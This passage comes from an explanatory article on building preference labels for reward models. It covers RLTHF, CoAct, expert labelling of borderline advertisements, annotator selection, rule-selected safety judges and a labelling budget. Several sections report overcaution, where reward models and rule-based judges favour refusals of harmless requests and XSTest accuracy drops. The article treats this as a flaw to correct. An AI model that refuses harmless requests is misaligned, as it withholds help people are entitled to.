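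The team ran this on a random quarter of HH-RLHF. In each round, humans labelled 4% of that quarter, or 1% of the whole dataset. After they had labelled 6% of the whole dataset, nearly 10,000 pairs, the reward model was 89.6% accurate on test pairs, compared with 74.7% for GPT-4o. That reward model then labelled all the training pairs, and a new reward model trained on those labels reached 91.8%. On Reddit summaries, human labels for 7% of the data raised accuracy from 78.8% to 88.0%.

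Most of this gain must come from the reward model applying the human corrections to similar pairs. Even if every human label had fixed an error, changing 6% of the labels would have raised accuracy by only 6 points. In a test that started with the weaker GPT-4o mini, accuracy rose from 75.0% to 87.7% in five rounds, but reached only 75.8% when the team neither repeated the human labels nor excluded doubtful AI labels. Checking a few labels therefore does little if many similar wrong ones remain in the training set.

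Xu and colleagues also trained a 3-billion-parameter model with DPO on each set of labels. Claude 3.5 Sonnet compared each trained model's answers with those of the starting model.

| Labels used for DPO | Win rate, HH-RLHF | Win rate, Reddit summaries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o plus randomly placed human labels | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| RLTHF | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| Original human labels, all pairs | 51.0% | 59.4% |
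| Human labels after flipping, all pairs | 55.7% | 60.2% |

The last row describes a choice that affects every result. The team used existing labels from the datasets to simulate human answers, after changing many of them, rather than collecting new ones from people. It trained a reward model on all the original labels, then reversed every label the model contradicted, which was 25% of those in HH-RLHF and 20% of those in the summaries. The resulting labels served as the ground truth for both simulating human answers and measuring accuracy.

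The team did this because human errors end up among the hard cases that RLTHF selects. A wrong human label looks much like a correct label on a difficult pair, since the reward model contradicts both. RLTHF then trains on the wrong label four times and spreads the error to similar pairs.

The higher win rate after flipping suggests that the flips helped overall, but it doesn't show that most of them were correct. In the audit by Song and colleagues, Gemini judged 18.4% of randomly chosen HH-RLHF labels wrong. If that rate holds here, at least a quarter of the flips reversed a correct label. Flipping also makes the ground truth easier for a reward model to learn, because every training label agrees with an earlier reward model. The 89.6% therefore probably overstates what 6% of real, error-prone human labels would achieve.

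The automatic reversals in step 4 are particularly risky for safety data. If GPT-4o correctly labels a helpful answer to the dog owner's question as better, but the reward model has learned to score refusals higher on questions about poison, the method can reverse the correct label without anyone seeing it. A developer could require a person to confirm reversals in the most severe categories and in those prone to over-refusal.

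### Checking confident AI labels too

Sending people only the cases in which the AI is unsure misses its confident mistakes. *CoAct* reserves some checks for those. The model answers each question eight times, and an answer's consistency is the share of the eight that reach the same final result. The most consistent answer becomes the preferred one and the least consistent becomes the rejected one. The method then divides the pairs into three groups:

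- Pairs whose preferred answer has the lowest consistency go to an oracle, a labeller that the method treats as correct.
- Some high-consistency pairs also go to the oracle, namely those whose questions are least like the ones it has already confirmed. The method measures this by distance between the model's internal representations.
- The remaining high-consistency pairs keep the model's own label.

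The search for confident errors worked well. By the fourth round on GSM8K, the oracle found the label wrong in 83% of the high-consistency pairs chosen by distance. The error rate was 70% when the least consistent pairs in the same group were chosen instead.

The oracle was GPT-5 with access to reference answers, not a human, and it labelled 300 pairs in each of four rounds. *CoAct* raised Llama-3-8B's accuracy on GSM8K from 23.5% to 43.6%, compared with 34.6% when the oracle labelled random pairs and 39.4% with the best competing selection rule. With oracle labels alone, *CoAct* reached only 36.4%, so its advantage over the best competing rule came from the unchecked AI labels and from new questions that the model wrote. The stronger Qwen3-4B finished at 94.8% with *CoAct* and 93.6% with random selection.

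The paper's bound shows why cheap labels can help. Suppose a developer has 1,000 correct labels and adds 10,000 AI labels, of which 25% are wrong at random. The AI labels count as 2,500 correct ones, so the shortfall from the best possible model shrinks by a factor of $\sqrt{1+2500/1000} \approx 1.9$. This calculation does not hold if the AI labels share mistakes.

Consistency is also a poor guide to safety. If a model answers the question about the neighbour's dog with seven poisoning recipes and one refusal, a developer who grouped answers by whether they complied would mark the recipe as preferred, with high confidence, because it is the more consistent response. For safety pairs, the labels need to come from a judge with a written policy, although the distance check could still help find that judge's confident errors.

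### Boundary cases for unsafe advertisements

Google's advertising team tested routing with human experts on a safety problem. Krause and Chang (2025), in *Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels*, describe how the team trained models to recognise problem advertisements such as clickbait:

1. A language model that has not yet trained on the task labels a large set of advertisements as clickbait or benign.
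2. The team clusters the two groups separately and looks for clusters that overlap.
3. Within each overlap, it finds the advertisements that lie closest together but have different labels, and sends these to experts. If there are too many, it favours those that cover more of the data.
4. It splits the expert labels at random, using some to fine-tune the model and the rest to test it.
5. The process repeats until the model agrees with the experts as well as they agree with each other, or until agreement stops improving.

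The team measured agreement with Cohen's kappa because policy experts disagree about many advertisements. Kappa between experts was 0.81 on an easier task and 0.78 on a harder one, while kappa between crowdworkers and experts was 0.59 and 0.41. No model reached the experts' level, so the team stopped when progress levelled off, after six rounds on the easier task and five on the harder one.

The comparison models trained on about 100,000 crowdsourced labels, while the others trained on 250 to 450 expert-labelled examples. The table shows each model's kappa with the experts.

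| Model | Task | 100,000 crowd labels | Under 500 expert-labelled examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 billion parameters | Easier | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| 1.8 billion parameters | Harder | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| 3.25 billion parameters | Easier | 0.36 | 0.56 |
| 3.25 billion parameters | Harder | 0.23 | 0.38 |

Only the larger model clearly improved, although the smaller one did as well as before with far fewer examples. The "10,000x" in the title refers to larger models in production, for which Krause and Chang give no detailed results. In this experiment, the number of examples fell by a factor of about 220 to 400.

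The expert set also had better labels and a higher share of positive examples, about 40% compared with about 5% in the crowdsourced set. The experiment didn't include a model trained on a few hundred random examples labelled by experts, so it's impossible to tell how much the boundary selection contributed. The team reports needing a kappa above 0.8 between experts to beat crowdsourced data reliably, which suggests that label quality mattered a lot.

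These models classify single advertisements, so the savings don't carry over directly to preference comparisons. The method is closer to collecting the safe-or-unsafe labels that help decide which pairs are worth comparing.

### Choosing the annotator along with the pair

If annotators differ in reliability, the most reliable one seems the obvious choice for every pair. *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* proves that this isn't always the most informative choice. With reliability $\beta$ and reward gap $g$, the label's information about the reward weights is proportional to

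$$\beta^2\,p(1-p), \qquad p = \sigma(\beta g)$$

for a fixed feature difference between the responses.

| Reward gap | Reliability 0.5 | Reliability 1 | Reliability 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.062 | 0.25 | 0.96 |
| 3 | 0.037 | 0.045 | 0.010 |

On the near tie, the most reliable annotator's label is about 15 times as informative as the least reliable one's. On the easy pair, the most reliable annotator's label is the least informative of the three, because that annotator picks the better response 99.8% of the time, so the answer is almost certain in advance. These comparisons apply to estimating the size of the gap. A developer who only needs to know which response is safer should still prefer the reliable annotator if the price is the same.

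The formula supports sending hard pairs to experts and easy ones to cheaper labellers. The paper also lets reliability vary by topic, so one person can be reliable on medicine but not on malware. At each step, its algorithm picks the pair and annotator that together add the most information.

The paper tested this on PRISM, a dataset of general conversations, with annotators in 14 groups and questions in 22 topics. After 5,000 labels, each reward model chose among answers that people had already scored. With labels collected in batches of 50, the chosen answers averaged 69.7 when the algorithm selected both pairs and annotators, 69.3 when it selected only annotators, 68.7 with random selection and 68.4 when it selected only pairs. With batches of 100, selecting both beat random selection by only half a point, and selecting only annotators did slightly worse than random.

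Estimating a reliability number for every annotator and topic also requires labels. These estimates can make an annotator whose values differ from the others' look unreliable. Liu and colleagues point out that the developer must first decide whether to estimate an average preference, a group's preference or each person's own.

### AI labels based on selected rules

An AI judge needs a policy to apply, but applying a long policy in full takes a lot of compute, and much of the policy is irrelevant to any given pair. Li, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Data-adaptive Safety Rules for Training Reward Models*, trained a small model, the Rule Adapter, to choose the rules. They started with 400 safety rules written by GPT-4 and kept the 100 that overlapped least. For each pair, the Rule Adapter picks five rules that are relevant to the prompt and on which the two responses are likely to differ most.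 Llama-3-70B scores both responses on those five rules, and the response with the higher average is labeled as preferred. Each pair therefore needs 10 scores instead of the 200 needed to apply all 100 rules.

Training on only 1,000 pairs labelled this way raised an existing 8-billion-parameter reward model's score on RewardBench's safety section from 92.7% to 95.1%. The score was 93.9% with labels based on all 100 rules, 93.3% with labels based on five random rules, and 93.4% when GPT-4 chose directly between the responses.

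The improvement came at the expense of harmless requests. On XSTest prompts that a model should answer, accuracy fell from 96.4% to 93.2%. The same thing happened when Li and colleagues relabelled 5,000 pairs from HH-RLHF and compared the results with the original human labels:

| RewardBench test | Rule-based labels | Human labels |
|---|---|---|
| Questions a model should refuse (Do Not Answer) | 90.1% | 72.8% |
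| Harmless questions that look harmful (XSTest) | 89.6% | 94.0% |
| Safety section overall | 93.7% | 91.2% |

One likely reason is that safety rules describe what a response must avoid, and a refusal rarely breaks any of them. For the dog owner's question, a rule against dangerous information may separate the two responses most clearly and lead the judge to choose the refusal. A developer could add rules that penalise unnecessary refusals, and could also use human labels for harmless requests that look harmful, where the rules work worst. Written rules have one advantage, which is that a judge can relabel the old pairs after a policy change for little more than the cost of computing.

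### A worked budget

Suppose a developer has \$10,000 and 20,000 unlabelled pairs, of which 2,000 are borderline. The prices and accuracies below are assumptions. The last two columns give the number of correct labels that \$100 is worth, calculated with the formula $N(1-2\varepsilon)^2$.

| Labeller | Price per label | Accuracy, ordinary pairs | Accuracy, borderline pairs | \$100 on ordinary pairs | \$100 on borderline pairs |
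|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI judge | \$0.01 | 85% | 35% | 4,900 | Harmful |
| Crowdworker | \$0.50 | 77% | 57% | 58 | 4 |
| Expert | \$10 | 95% | 85% | 8 | 5 |

The judge is by far the best value on ordinary pairs. On borderline pairs it is wrong more often than right, so adding more of its labels for those pairs makes the model worse. This problem isn't visible in its overall accuracy, which is 80%. Experts are slightly better value than crowdworkers on borderline pairs, even though they cost 20 times as much.

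One reasonable way to divide the money is:

| Purchase | Cost |
|---|---|
| Judge labels all 20,000 pairs, once in each order | \$400 |
| Experts label 200 random pairs | \$2,000 |
| Crowdworkers label 3,000 ordinary pairs, spread across types of harm | \$1,500 |
| Experts label 450 borderline pairs | \$4,500 |
| A second expert labels 60 of those pairs | \$600 |
| Reserve for policy changes and corrections | \$1,000 |

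The random sample comes early because the developer doesn't yet know where the judge fails. About 20 of its 200 pairs should be borderline, and the judge should be wrong on about 13 of those and 27 of the other 180. The developer can then look for more pairs like those 13, and for pairs on which the judge changes its answer when the order of the responses changes.

The crowd labels are most useful where they agree with the judge. If the crowd and the judge make independent mistakes, they agree on about 2,070 of the 3,000 pairs and are right on 95% of those. That matches the experts' accuracy on ordinary pairs, and the crowd labour costs about 73 cents per agreed pair. Shared mistakes would lower the accuracy, and the expert sample gives a rough check on how often they occur.

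The developer should also drop the judge's labels on the borderline pairs that no expert has seen. Experts label about 470 of the 2,000, including those in the random sample. If the judge's labels stay on the other 1,530, only 47% of the borderline labels are right, even after more than \$4,500 of expert work. Dropping them leaves fewer labels, 85% of which are right.

If the experts' sample showed that the judge was right on 60% of borderline pairs, its labels could be kept. By the same formula, its labels on all 2,000 pairs would be worth about 80 correct ones, compared with about 220 for the 450 expert labels. The expert labels would still add more, because the judge would have no more borderline pairs to label.
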